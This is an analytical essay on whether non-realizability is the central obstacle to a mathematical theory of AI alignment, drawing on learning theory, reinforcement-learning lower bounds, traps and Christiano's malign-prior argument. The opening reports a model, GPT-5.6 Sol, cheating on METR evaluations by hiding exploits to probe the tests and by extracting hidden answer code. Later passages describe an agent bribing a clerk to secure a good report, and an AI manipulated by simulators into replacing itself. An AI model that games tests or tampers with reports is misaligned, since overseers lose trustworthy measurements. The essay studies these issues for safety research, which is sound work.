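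A model can also cope well with its environment and score highly by behaving in ways nobody wanted. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions in one task to learn about the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and concluded that the time-horizon measurement depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. It also noted that the prompts and the software around the model can affect how often it cheats.

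METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update found continued exponential progress on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

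Other evidence from the same month is mixed. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark of professional work in areas such as law, biology and chip design. It was designed to be very hard, and the best model scored 12 per cent. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than benchmarks suggest. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), discusses an investigation in which METR estimated that progress at Anthropic has become about twice as fast, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research. Research at a company is messy and open-ended, so this finding supports the objection more directly than a benchmark score does, though Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

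All these measurements concern how much useful work a system does. An assistant that finishes half of its 16-hour tasks may be worth a lot of money even if it fails badly at the other half. For alignment, it matters what the system does when it fails, and whether it ever does something irreversible.

### Whether anyone can explain the success

If researchers knew why networks do well on data they haven't seen, they could build that reason into a theory of alignment in place of realizability. Classical learning theory once seemed likely to explain this. Its main results, including those of VC theory, are generalization bounds, which put an upper limit on the gap between a network's error rates on its training examples and on new ones. The limit depends on how rich the class of possible functions is compared with the number of training examples.

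A blog post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), describes how Zhang and colleagues undermined this approach in 2016. They used standard methods to train image-recognition networks on random labels instead of the correct ones. On CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the networks still fitted their training examples almost perfectly, and training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the correct labels. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels it trained on.

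A network that has memorized random labels does no better than chance on new pictures. With ten categories, it gets about 90 per cent of them wrong, while its training error is close to zero, so the gap is about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class of networks, the training algorithm and the number of pictures has to allow for that gap. These stay the same when the researchers restore the correct labels, so the bound must also allow a 90-point gap for the useful network, although the real gap is far smaller. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it doesn't depend on the labels, which are what differ between the two cases.

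The bounds fail here because the function class is rich enough to fit anything, including noise. Non-realizability isn't the cause, since the bounds never required the truth to be in the class, and large networks can approximate almost any function anyway. A theory that doesn't assume realizability can therefore still fail to explain deep learning, which counts against calling non-realizability the main obstacle.

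Ten years later, the success still lacks an agreed explanation. Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes that a fundamental understanding is still missing. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is on its way. They model it on physics, and it would prioritize accurate predictions of coarse quantities, such as a network's average error, over rigorous worst-case bounds.

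Their evidence includes regularities that researchers have already found. The error of large models falls along a predictable curve as developers add data, computing power and weights. Engineers can use a mathematical analysis of very wide networks to tune the learning rate on a small network and carry it over to a large one. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, to some extent even when one is trained on images and the other on text.

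Simon and colleagues also recognize that the explanation must involve the data. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, deep learning must exploit some structure that its datasets share. They mention that word frequencies follow a similar law in many languages, and that researchers can model images and texts as parts made of smaller parts. A theory of natural data is one of ten open problems that they expect researchers to solve within a decade, and none of the ten concerns whether the truth is in a network's hypothesis class.

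*Quick Paper Review* (2026), by the same blogger who wrote about the random labels, argues that the case for there being some theory is stronger than the case for that theory being broad or useful. So far, it says, the field has mostly explained facts that people already knew. The exception is the method for carrying settings over to larger networks, which engineers could also have found by experiment or with toy models. Researchers in learning mechanics also don't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so the theory couldn't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing networks.

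A commenter under the earlier post was more patient with the field, comparing it to physics before the Second World War, when physicists understood the hydrogen atom well long before they could explain everything about the sun. The blogger answered that physicists by then knew what the sun was made of and what powered it, while nobody has a comparable account of how training produces a capable system. In a later comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the blogger became slightly more positive after reading about one newer line of work.

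Even if Simon and colleagues succeed, an average-case theory would not give Kosoy the kind of proof she wants. It might make useful predictions about how often a system errs on typical inputs and still not rule out a rare, disastrous action. But it would show that people can build a successful theory of learning systems without first solving non-realizability.

### Kosoy's reply

In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo on the value of theoretical research, Kosoy accepted that networks succeed on many real problems, but pointed out that in general they shouldn't. Theorems show that learning from arbitrary data can be infeasible even in a realizable setting, where the network could represent the correct model exactly. In such cases, neither training nor any other practical algorithm will find that model. The real world must therefore have properties that make it learnable. Because the same methods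 work on text, sound and images, she expects these properties to have a simple mathematical description, though nobody has found one. She again guesses that it involves how things consist of parts, and also how far processes at different scales of space and time are independent of each other.

This matters because people who can't state the property can't tell where it stops holding. A sceptic can answer that it has held in one new domain after another, which is ordinary evidence that it will hold in the next. Kosoy responds that a trend may continue smoothly up to some threshold and then change completely. She compares AI with climate change, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without that physics, people would have only a correlation and could argue forever about what it meant.

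Her reply is a problem for anyone who thinks non-realizability is the central obstacle. If learning can be hopeless even when the hypothesis class contains the truth, and can succeed when it doesn't, then realizability doesn't separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Infra-Bayesianism makes a weaker assumption, that an incomplete description of the world can be good enough to act on. This may be related to whatever lets neural networks learn, but nobody has shown that it is.

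Kosoy's other argument is about what an aligned AI would have to do. A harmless AI is easy to build, since a program that does nothing is harmless, but she thinks people also need AI powerful enough to defend them against dangerous AI built by others. Such a system would have to model the world and make long-term plans better than any human can. That is far outside the training data of a system that imitates people, and she considers it extremely unclear whether the system would stay aligned. Developers couldn't rely on fixing problems as they appeared, because a fatal mistake would leave nobody to fix them.

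Part of this argument rests on how language models looked in 2023. Kosoy described them as attempts to imitate humans and said they weren't strongly superhuman except in the breadth of their knowledge. When Petillo raised the possibility of adding reinforcement learning, Kosoy agreed that people should prepare for something more powerful than imitation. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that software can check, and Newsroom America credits it with gains in coding and mathematics. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts as well as from human writing, so a task that no person has done may still resemble its training. In the ARC puzzles, Astra needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. Kosoy's point about the limits of imitation is therefore much weaker now.

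Her question about alignment has not. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a model that is better at a task can also be better at getting around its rules. Live Science also reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Neither case shows that a missing hypothesis was responsible, but they give little reason to assume that good behaviour generalises as readily as competence does.

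The argument about defence has held up best because it doesn't depend on how developers build the AI. A defender against hostile AI faces an opponent that looks for its mistakes, as Omega looked for Bob's. High average performance is then a poor guide, because the opponent can choose the cases where the defender fails. AISI makes a similar point about attackers who can force a model into rare, unsafe states. It also lists as an open question whether researchers can prove learning guarantees for agents that run on leading developers' hardware, citing Kosoy's work.

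The change in timelines is a bigger problem for her programme. In 2023 she thought that AI capable of threatening human existence was still decades away. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away. Naam's data suggest a slower pace, and METR's estimate is uncertain. But if the extrapolation is even roughly right, a theory that takes decades to develop will come too late, and developers will have to rely on practical methods of correction despite the gaps in those methods.

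## The objection that very large networks represent the truth closely enough

Some of Kosoy's critics think the practical success of deep learning shows that its networks have good hypotheses, though it could mean only that the networks recover well from bad ones. These critics accept that no network contains an exact description of the world, but they deny that an agent needs one. Modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. Such a network can fit almost any function, and training tends to find a simple one. On this view, the network's hypothesis class contains a description of the world within some small error ε of the truth.

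This is *approximate realizability*. Kosoy's complexity argument rules out only exact descriptions, so it doesn't refute this idea. Whether approximate realizability is enough for alignment depends on how small the error is, how one measures it, and what the agent does with its predictions.

### Why a large network might come close

The best-known support for this objection is the universal approximation theorem. Under the theorem, a network with a single layer of computing units, or neurons, between its input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, provided it has enough neurons and the inputs stay within a bounded range.

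The network needed to represent the truth closely enough can be impossibly large. Zach Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, compares the construction behind the theorem to a lookup table. A table for a function with ten inputs, each with ten possible values, needs ten billion entries. With a million inputs, as for a large photograph, no computer could store the table. Furman adds that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that must approximate arbitrary smooth functions.

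Networks can still succeed if the functions people care about are not arbitrary. A Boolean circuit combines simple logic gates, each of which takes only a few bits as input. If a circuit of moderate size can compute a function, so can a neural network of moderate size. Furman thinks recognizing images and translating languages are problems of this kind, because one can solve them in steps and reuse intermediate results.

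The flexibility also does less harm than statisticians once expected. A network can fit its training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict new data well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains this with "soft inductive biases": the designer keeps a very flexible class but gives a mild preference to simpler hypotheses that fit the data. Wilson argues that long-standing generalization bounds already cover this case. One such bound applies to a countable list of hypotheses. Give each hypothesis h a prior weight P(h) before seeing any data, and draw n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list satisfies

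$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The random-label experiment showed that bounds that depend only on the class of networks are uninformative, but this bound depends on which function training found. Suppose there are 50,000 training pictures in ten categories, δ is one per cent, and a function that takes b bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. For a function of 1,000 bits, the gap between the two error rates is at most about 8 percentage points. Memorizing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits. The bound then exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing, as it should for a network that has only memorized noise.

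The bound is useful only if training finds simple functions. Furman's evidence that it does comes from studies of the insides of trained networks. In one experiment, a small network was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It first memorized the training examples, about 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. By then the weights implemented a method that places each number on a circle and adds the angles. In a network that classifies photographs, researchers found a detector for dog heads that combines simpler detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

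Furman hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical way to search for simple programs built from parts. He combines this with the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If both are right, the space of programs contains a good enough description of the world, and training searches for it.

This is the most ambitious version of the objection, and Furman qualifies it. Clean examples are rare, and he is much more confident about networks that learn to predict than about reinforcement learning. One commenter also noted that the choice of architecture still affects how well networks generalize, which a general preference for simplicity wouldn't explain. The argument also has a gap. The thesis about physics doesn't limit how long the simulation may run, but Furman claims only that networks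 can express *efficient* programs, and a program that simulates the world may be far too slow to qualify.

### Fitting, approximating and containing

The objection conflates three abilities: fitting the training data, approximating a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, and containing an exact model of an environment that responds to the agent.

The random-label experiment establishes only the ability to fit, since its networks were useless on new pictures.

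The universal approximation theorem and the result about circuits show that suitable weights exist. Wilson's bounds limit the error on new data for whatever weights training finds, whether or not the truth is in the class. The bounds assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data. They also limit only the average error, so a network can satisfy them and still be badly wrong about a few rare inputs.

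None of these results shows that a network's class contains an environment that responds to the agent. Such an environment is a function from the whole history of actions and observations to the probabilities of the next observation. The universal approximation theorem concerns how large a network must be to approximate a fixed function. If the environment contains the network, the function changes whenever the network grows, so the theorem does not cover it.

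In Legg's sequence, no network of any size achieves a small ε. An opponent runs a copy of the network and always produces the bit to which the network gives the lower probability, so the network never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. If the developers build a network a thousand times larger, the opponent can run a copy of that one, and the error is as large as before. Few environments are this hostile, but anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can search for inputs on which the model fails.

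Even without an opponent, the agent's own choices can also make the network less accurate. Its average error may be low on the histories it trained on, but a new policy can lead to histories that were rare or absent in training. A planner makes this worse because it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward, and so tends to pick policies whose value the model overestimates.

### How small the error must be when the agent acts

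For pure prediction, a small error stays small. If an agent's prior gives the true hypothesis in a deterministic world a weight of one in a billion, the agent makes at most 29 wrong guesses. Now suppose the truth has no weight, but one hypothesis with that weight gives the actual next symbol a probability of 0.999 every time. After n symbols, the probability that the agent assigned in advance to what happened is at least w × 0.999ⁿ, where w is the weight of this hypothesis. Each wrong guess at least halves that probability, so the number of wrong guesses is at most

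$$\log_2\frac{1}{w}+n\log_2\frac{1}{0.999}$$

Over a million symbols, this allows about 1,470 wrong guesses, or roughly one in 680. The original limit no longer applies, but a weaker one does, and it loosens gradually as the hypothesis gets less accurate. So for prediction, theorists have something like an engineer's safety margin. Furman mentions a more general version, in which Solomonoff induction's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. The nearly true hypothesis must still give every symbol that might occur some probability, because assigning zero to the actual symbol even once would eliminate it.

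Acting is less forgiving, because an early error can change everything that follows. The usual measure of error here is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that, after every possible history, the agent's model is within e of the true distribution over what happens next. Each step adds at most e to the discrepancy, so after t steps the model and the truth can differ by at most te about any event so far. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent can misjudge the expected reward at that point by at most te. Over H steps, it can misjudge the value of a policy by up to

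$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}te=\frac{eH(H-1)}{2}\approx\frac{eH^2}{2}$$

With e = 0.001 and H = 1,000, that is 500 out of a possible 1,000.

A simple case comes close to this limit. A machine pays one coin per step while it works. After each step, it has a one in a thousand chance of breaking permanently, but the agent's model assumes that it never breaks, so the model is wrong by only 0.001 per step.

| Steps | Agent's forecast | True expected payout | Overestimate | Approximate limit eH²/2 |
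|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 368 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 |

The error can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a second machine pays a certain 0.7 coins per step, or 700 coins over 1,000 steps. The agent expects 1,000 coins from the first machine and so prefers it, but on average it ends up with only 632. Over 10,000 steps, the same choice costs 6,000 coins. (The limit in the last row is larger than the total reward, so it gives no information.)

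The loss is this large because the breakdown is permanent. If the agent could repair the machine within ten steps, it would lose only about ten coins in 1,000 steps. An agent that observes the real outcome and replans after each step can also correct many of its errors before they accumulate. But it has to rely on its model for decisions it can't reverse.

To keep the limit at one per cent of the possible reward, e must be about 0.02/H. For 1,000 steps this is 0.00002, fifty times smaller than in the example. A commenter under Furman's post asked whether greater accuracy doesn't require exponentially more computing power. If, for illustration, halving the error took ten times as much computation, a fiftyfold reduction would take more than 400,000 times as much.

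Developers also can't easily tell how small ε is. They can measure how often a network predicts badly, but some of that is due to randomness that no predictor could remove, and they would need to know the true probabilities to tell how much. Average accuracy on test data also isn't enough for the bound, which requires a small error after every history that the agent's plans might produce. A given network may have a small ε without anyone being able to confirm that it is small enough for a long plan.

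### Good features and a hidden reward

The calculation so far assumes that the agent already has a nearly correct model. An agent that is still learning must also find that model among the others in its class. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether learning is easy when the class contains a good approximation. Their agent has a feature extractor, such as most of a trained neural network, which turns each situation and possible action into a list of d numbers. Some weighted sum of these numbers gives the value of every action to within a small error, and the agent only has to learn the weights.

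The hard case is a tree of two-way choices. With 30 levels, the tree has 2²⁹ end states, about 537 million. One end state gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The agent knows the whole tree except which end state gives the reward.

Now suppose each end state's list of features is a random direction in a space with many dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular to each other. If we use the features of the rewarded state as the weights, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and close to 0 for all the others. The features therefore allow a good approximation whichever state has the reward. But they don't help the agent find that state, and it learns almost nothing about the remaining states from an unsuccessful try.

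The constants in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) imply that about 16,000 numbers per state, called features, are enough to keep the approximation error at 0.1. But in the worst case, to be sure of finding the reward, an agent still has to try about 268 million states on average, as many as it would with no features at all.

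If the features could represent the values exactly, an agent in a deterministic world would need a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A small approximation error can make the same problem intractable. Hard cases appear once the error is about √(H/d), up to a constant factor. With 100 times as many features, hard cases exist at a tenth of the error, so making a network larger helps only if its approximation error falls fast enough.

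Part of the same paper weakens the case for non-realizability as the central obstacle. Du and colleagues also considered agents that choose directly among policies. They constructed problems in which the best policy is exactly in the class and clearly separated from the other policies, but the agent still needs exponentially many attempts to identify it.

Lattimore and colleagues found that an agent can test only a few well-chosen actions, however many are available, if it accepts a loss larger than the approximation error ε. The loss is then of order ε√d, where d is the number of features. With an error of 0.001 and 100 features, about 630 tests are enough to find an action within roughly 0.03 of the best. With 10,000 features, the upper bound on the loss rises to nearly 0.3.

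The loss recurs if the agent has to keep choosing. Over n rounds, the bound allows the total loss to include a term of order εn√d, up to a logarithmic factor, so the allowed loss per round doesn't shrink to zero. It did shrink to zero for the two slot machines when the truth was in the class.

The bound is worse for reinforcement learning over many steps. The agent in this part of the paper discounts each later reward by a factor γ, so it effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. This multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ)². If γ is 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead and the bound grows by a factor of 10,000. With 100 features, an error of 0.001 then permits a loss on the order of 100, which is as large as the total reward available. Lattimore and colleagues believe that nobody can improve on this factor.

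These are worst cases. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) points out that the features in the hard example are uninformative even though they allow an accurate approximation. Du and colleagues argue that the example isn't contrived, because almost any choice of features produces a hard case. But "almost any" refers to random features on a tree with one hidden reward, a problem that amounts to guessing and that no general method could solve quickly. A trained network's features come from highly structured data, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will be equally useless. It does refute the claim that a good approximation is always enough.

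Several kinds of structure avoid the problem, and how one measures the model's error is especially important. Du and colleagues proved one of their results for models in which each probability is nearly correct, and they concede that this may be a weak condition. If a million outcomes each have a probability of one in a million, a model that gives the first half a probability of zero and doubles the rest is wrong by only one millionth about any single outcome, but its error in total variation is one half. A small error in total variation does allow efficient learning for some models with a linear structure.

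Demonstrations help too. If the best policy is linear in the features and the agent can watch an expert follow it, simple imitation needs only a moderate number of examples. Starting the agent in the kinds of situations that a good policy would reach also helps. Language models get something like both from human text before reinforcement learning begins, which may be one reason they don't face the search in the tree. This advantage should weaken on tasks that no person has shown them how to do.

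Ordinary prediction avoids the √d loss. Lattimore and colleagues give an average squared error of order d/n + ε² for n examples when new cases come from the same source as the training data. With enough data, the error falls to about ε², the squared error of the approximation itself. Approximate realizability is therefore much more useful for a system that predicts than for one that acts.

### Functions a network can represent but not learn

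Even an exact description in the class doesn't help if training can't find it. In replies to comments on his post, Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A large enough network can represent such a program, including its key. But if ordinary training could find it in a reasonable time, the same method would distinguish pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones and so break widely used cryptography. Exact Bayesian learning would find the function from the data, but only with far more computation than anyone has.

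For such a function, a trained network is much like an agent with a misspecified prior. The function is formally in the network's class, but training never finds it from the evidence. The error is also large in total variation, because a network that treats each bit as a fair coin flip is off by one half every time. As with Kosoy's pseudorandom generator, the error is harmless until the agent deals with someone who has the key.

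Parity functions are simpler. A parity function computes whether the number of ones among k of its n input bits is odd. A commenter under Furman's post notes that networks can learn these functions in roughly nᵏ steps, which is close to the computational limit. With 100 input bits, this is about a million steps when k is 3 and 10²⁰ when k is 10.

The same commenter recalled an experiment that combined several easy image problems in this way. The network stopped learning at about four problems without feedback on the separate problems, but could learn about twenty with it. The combined function was the same in both cases, so the training signal determined whether the network could find it. Furman adds that what a network learns early can affect what it can learn later, which doesn't happen in Bayesian learning.

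Defenders of the objection can reply that most useful tasks come with intermediate steps and don't hide their structure as cryptography does. That is plausible, and it fits the success of deep learning. But this defence relies on a property of the tasks and the training method rather than on the size of the network's class. Kosoy likewise thinks the real world must have some property that makes it learnable.

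### Whether pretraining resembles Solomonoff induction

A theory could still support the objection if it showed which programs training finds. Furman hopes for help from singular learning theory, which studies cases where many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. Simple functions leave more of the weights free to vary, so they take up more of the space that training searches. *Proof idea*, an early sketch, proposes using the theory to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers, the networks behind language models, amounts to Solomonoff induction restricted to programs with limited computation. The network would then predict about as well as any program in that restricted set.

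*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, which is largely sympathetic to the theory, points out that its main prediction holds in the limit of infinite data only if the simplified model of the network's errors is exactly right. Even a tiny mismatch can remove the structure the prediction depends on. One example is splitting a large table of weights into two smaller ones. The prediction would require some of the numbers that describe the table to be exactly zero, but in real networks they shrink gradually without reaching zero. The paper argues that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong answer. The theory therefore can't yet explain why being close to the truth is good enough.

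Researchers also disagree about what pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, approximates. Some think that the resulting model does something like Solomonoff induction as it reads its context, starting from a good prior. Others think of the model as a *circuit prior* updated on the training data. A circuit prior gives more weight to hypotheses that a small circuit can compute, whereas Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to short programs. On this view, the circuits that remain after training may also do some induction, but it is harder to say which explanations they favour. The post *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* finds it plausible that some version of the circuit prior is more correct, but leaves open whether that prior generalizes well.

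The choice affects which worlds the network can represent. A program that repeats one operation a billion times can be very short, so Solomonoff's prior gives it substantial weight. A circuit that does the same calculation step by step needs a billion copies of the operation. If pretrained models embody a circuit prior, any hypothesis that takes more computation than the network can perform is outside the class, even if its description is short. A model can extend this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, but it still can't simulate a world full of other computers, some of them running models as large as itself. It would have to use an approximation that takes less computation, and the safety of its plans would depend on the errors in that approximation.

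## The objection that other problems in the theory of agents matter more

Suppose an AI's prior contained an exact description of the real world, and the AI had enough computing power to use it, so it made no approximation errors. If non-realizability is the central obstacle to a theory of alignment, most of the difficulty should be gone in this case.

If the real world is computable, AIXI would not face non-realizability, because its prior gives some weight to every computable environment. Yet AIXI would still have several of the problems on Kosoy's 2023 list. Other researchers start from other problems that a perfect prior wouldn't solve either.

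### One irreversible choice

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes an agent that has to choose between two actions, A and B, in one of two possible environments. In environment 1, A leads to a good state and B to a bad one. In environment 2, it is the other way round. Neither state has an exit, so each is permanent. To put numbers on this, suppose that the good state pays one coin per step and the bad one pays nothing. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's expected regret is:

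| What the agent does | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 0 | 1,000 |
| Takes B | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 500 | 500 |

No other policy escapes the problem. If the agent takes A with probability p, its regret over n steps is (1 − p)n in environment 1 and pn in environment 2. These add up to n, so

$$\max\{(1-p)n,\;pn\}\;\ge\;\frac n2$$

With the two slot machines, the bound on the loss per pull shrank to zero. Here the agent loses at least half a coin per step in one of the environments, however long it continues. Both environments are in its hypothesis class, and after a single reward it knows for certain which one it is in, but by then the knowledge is useless.

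When actions can be irreversible, Kosoy faults the usual guarantees rather than the agent, because no agent could match the best policy without already knowing the environment. That seems right, but a theory of alignment still needs a different standard for judging the agent in these cases, because irreversible actions are the ones people most need guarantees about.

One approach is to let the agent get information before it acts. If it can consult an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time, its expected regret falls from 500 coins to 50 in either environment. Kosoy has proved a regret bound for an AI that can hand decisions to a person, without assuming that the environment is free of traps. She assumes that the person avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action, and the AI takes only actions it is fairly confident the person could take. Another of her proposals starts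 from actions the designers know to be safe. Trying these may reveal more safe actions, and she compares the agent with the best policy it could discover this way. She warns that with a rich prior, an agent can only approximately discover which new actions are safe. Both of Kosoy's proposals would need their assumptions about people or safe actions even if the AI's prior were perfect.

Traps also make planning much harder, because the agent has to plan for all its hypotheses at once, before it can safely test any. If there were no traps, it could explore until it knew its environment and then plan for that one alone, and what it lost by exploring would become negligible over time. Kosoy notes that even approximating the best plan for all the hypotheses is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every large case. This is true even with only a few hypotheses, none of which involves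 chance.

Traps can be social as well as physical. Other agents have memories, so an AI that is caught deceiving someone can't return to the time when that person trusted it.

### Forty digits

An agent can also fail badly where every mistake is reversible. In another of Kosoy's examples, the agent enters a password at a terminal, one binary digit at a time. After the last digit, the right password gives it access to a state where it receives a reward at every step, while a wrong one sends it back to the beginning.

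If the password has 40 binary digits, there are 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. An agent that never repeats a failed attempt needs about 550 billion attempts on average. At one attempt per second, that takes more than 17,000 years.

The truth is again in the agent's prior, which gives each password a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. In pure prediction, an agent that gives the truth this much weight makes at most 40 wrong guesses. The agent at the terminal does even better at prediction, since it can forecast that each attempt will fail and be right almost every time, but it gets no reward.

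An agent's regret can grow much faster than the length of the shortest description of its environment, which is roughly how much the agent has to learn. This environment takes little more than 40 bits to describe. If the terminal rejected each wrong digit immediately, the agent would need at most 40 corrections. But the task is hopeless because a failed attempt rules out only one password in a trillion. The tree with one hidden reward, which Du and colleagues studied, is hard for the same reason.

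A password is random information that can only be found by brute force. Kosoy's proposed solution is to separate such information from the structured part of an environment, here the rules of the terminal, and to require the agent to learn only the structured part quickly. A long search would then add little regret, because the agent wouldn't be compared with one that already knows the password.

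Weakening the guarantee in this way makes it achievable. The weaker standard is reasonable for terminals, but it would be a poor one for human preferences if learning what someone wants were like guessing a password. People answer questions and give hints, so an AI can usually learn what they want much faster than by trial and error, though it still needs a goal that refers to the right things.

### A goal about things the agent can't see

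AIXI's goal is a function of what it observes. People often care about things they never observe, such as how many strangers have malaria. A designer could try to translate a goal of this kind into one about observations. If U(x) is the value of a state of the world x, and o is everything the agent observes, the translated goal is the average

$$u(o)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(x)\mid o\,]$$

Suppose that U is 1 if nobody in a district has malaria and 0 otherwise, and that the agent sees only a report from the local clinics. The agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the clinics are honest and a 10 per cent chance that they report no cases whatever happens. It pays for a treatment campaign that would work if the clinics were honest. It then reads that there are no cases, and u is 0.9.

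Suppose that the clinics are dishonest and their campaign has failed. Sending outside doctors would have cured everyone, but the report would have been the same. The agent has no regret measured by u, since no other policy could have led to a better report, but its loss measured by U is as large as possible. This happens even though its prior included the possibility that the clinics were dishonest. Kosoy makes the general point that the translated goal averages over possible worlds, whereas a guarantee is supposed to hold in the particular world the agent is in.

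Better knowledge could make an agent's behavior worse. An agent that knows exactly how the clinics compile their reports may see that bribing a clerk is cheaper than curing anyone. If its goal is only to receive a good report, it will bribe the clerk, even though its model of the world is correct in every detail.

Kosoy adds that different agents observe different things. An AI with a thousand cameras and a person with two eyes can't share a goal stated in terms of observations, because their observations are of different types. A theory that defines all goals this way can't express the idea that an AI wants what its user wants.

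John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes a related difficulty he calls the pointers problem. He argues that human values are about variables in people's own models of the world, many of which people infer and never see directly. To act on those values, an AI has to know which parts of its own model correspond to those variables. An exact physical description of the district would list the position of every particle, but it wouldn't label any of them as part of a sick child. An AI could probably recover a doctor's concept of malaria from such a description fairly well, but for dignity or fairness it might find several candidates, or none that fits.

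The pointers problem is not entirely separate from non-realizability. Even if an AI has a correct model of the world, its user may not, and may value something that exists only in their mistaken model. The AI's exact description of the world then contains nothing for that value to refer to, because the user's model is wrong.

Kosoy states the goal in its own vocabulary of hidden states and connects each environment to that vocabulary with an explicit translation. This makes learning harder, because removing traps is no longer enough to guarantee that an agent can learn to do well. It also raises the question of why the real world should fit a vocabulary that is merely part of what the agent happens to value. She therefore looks for vocabularies compatible with anything the agent might observe.

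### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, has described a stranger problem for an agent with a universal prior, and Kosoy explained it on AXRP in 2022. The prior measures simplicity by program length, halving a program's weight with every additional bit. Each program has to predict what the agent will observe, and the laws of physics alone aren't enough for that. The program also needs *bridge rules*, which specify where in the universe the agent's camera is and how the particles there become pixels. These rules may be much longer than the laws.

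In Kosoy's example of what can go wrong, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel turns black. The agent considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because nothing in physics singles out that camera. But "all pixels black" is a very simple event in the agent's own terms, so the hypothesis is only slightly longer than the true one. If it is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the true hypothesis's weight, and it keeps that share until the camera goes dark, because the two make identical predictions until then.

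Christiano's argument replaces the towel with an adversary. The prior includes programs that describe universes with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. Suppose that some of these beings want to influence our universe and know that people here are building a powerful AI with a universal prior. They simulate what the AI sees and write the results in a place in their own universe that is very easy to specify. The program "run that universe and read the results from that place" then predicts the AI's observations without needing our long bridge rules. If this makes it 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, it has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight, and the AI becomes practically certain that it is in the simulation.

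The beings make accurate predictions until a moment of their choosing. Then they predict something wonderful if the AI replaces itself with a program they have designed, and something terrible if it doesn't. The AI complies. It would lose confidence in the hypothesis once the prediction proved false, but by then it has already been replaced. The beings might also threaten a disaster if the AI ever departs from a certain policy. If the AI always obeys, it never finds out that the threat was empty. An AI that only makes forecasts is also vulnerable if people act irreversibly on one false forecast.

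A grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives the true hypothesis some probability, does little to protect an agent from attackers. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to specify, the agent can make at most 1,000 wrong guesses in a deterministic world, but the attackers need only one. This bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do.

Kosoy says the argument sounds absurd at first, but she has found it more convincing the longer she has thought about it. It depends on several guesses: that such beings exist in simple universes, that they care about ours, that they can identify the right AI, and that their program is shorter, which nobody can check by writing down the two programs and comparing them.

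A real AI also couldn't run a hypothesis containing a whole civilization simulating the AI, because the computational limits that exclude the real world from its hypothesis class exclude these universes too. A class broad enough to contain our world exactly may also include them, so assuming realizability could make this particular problem worse.

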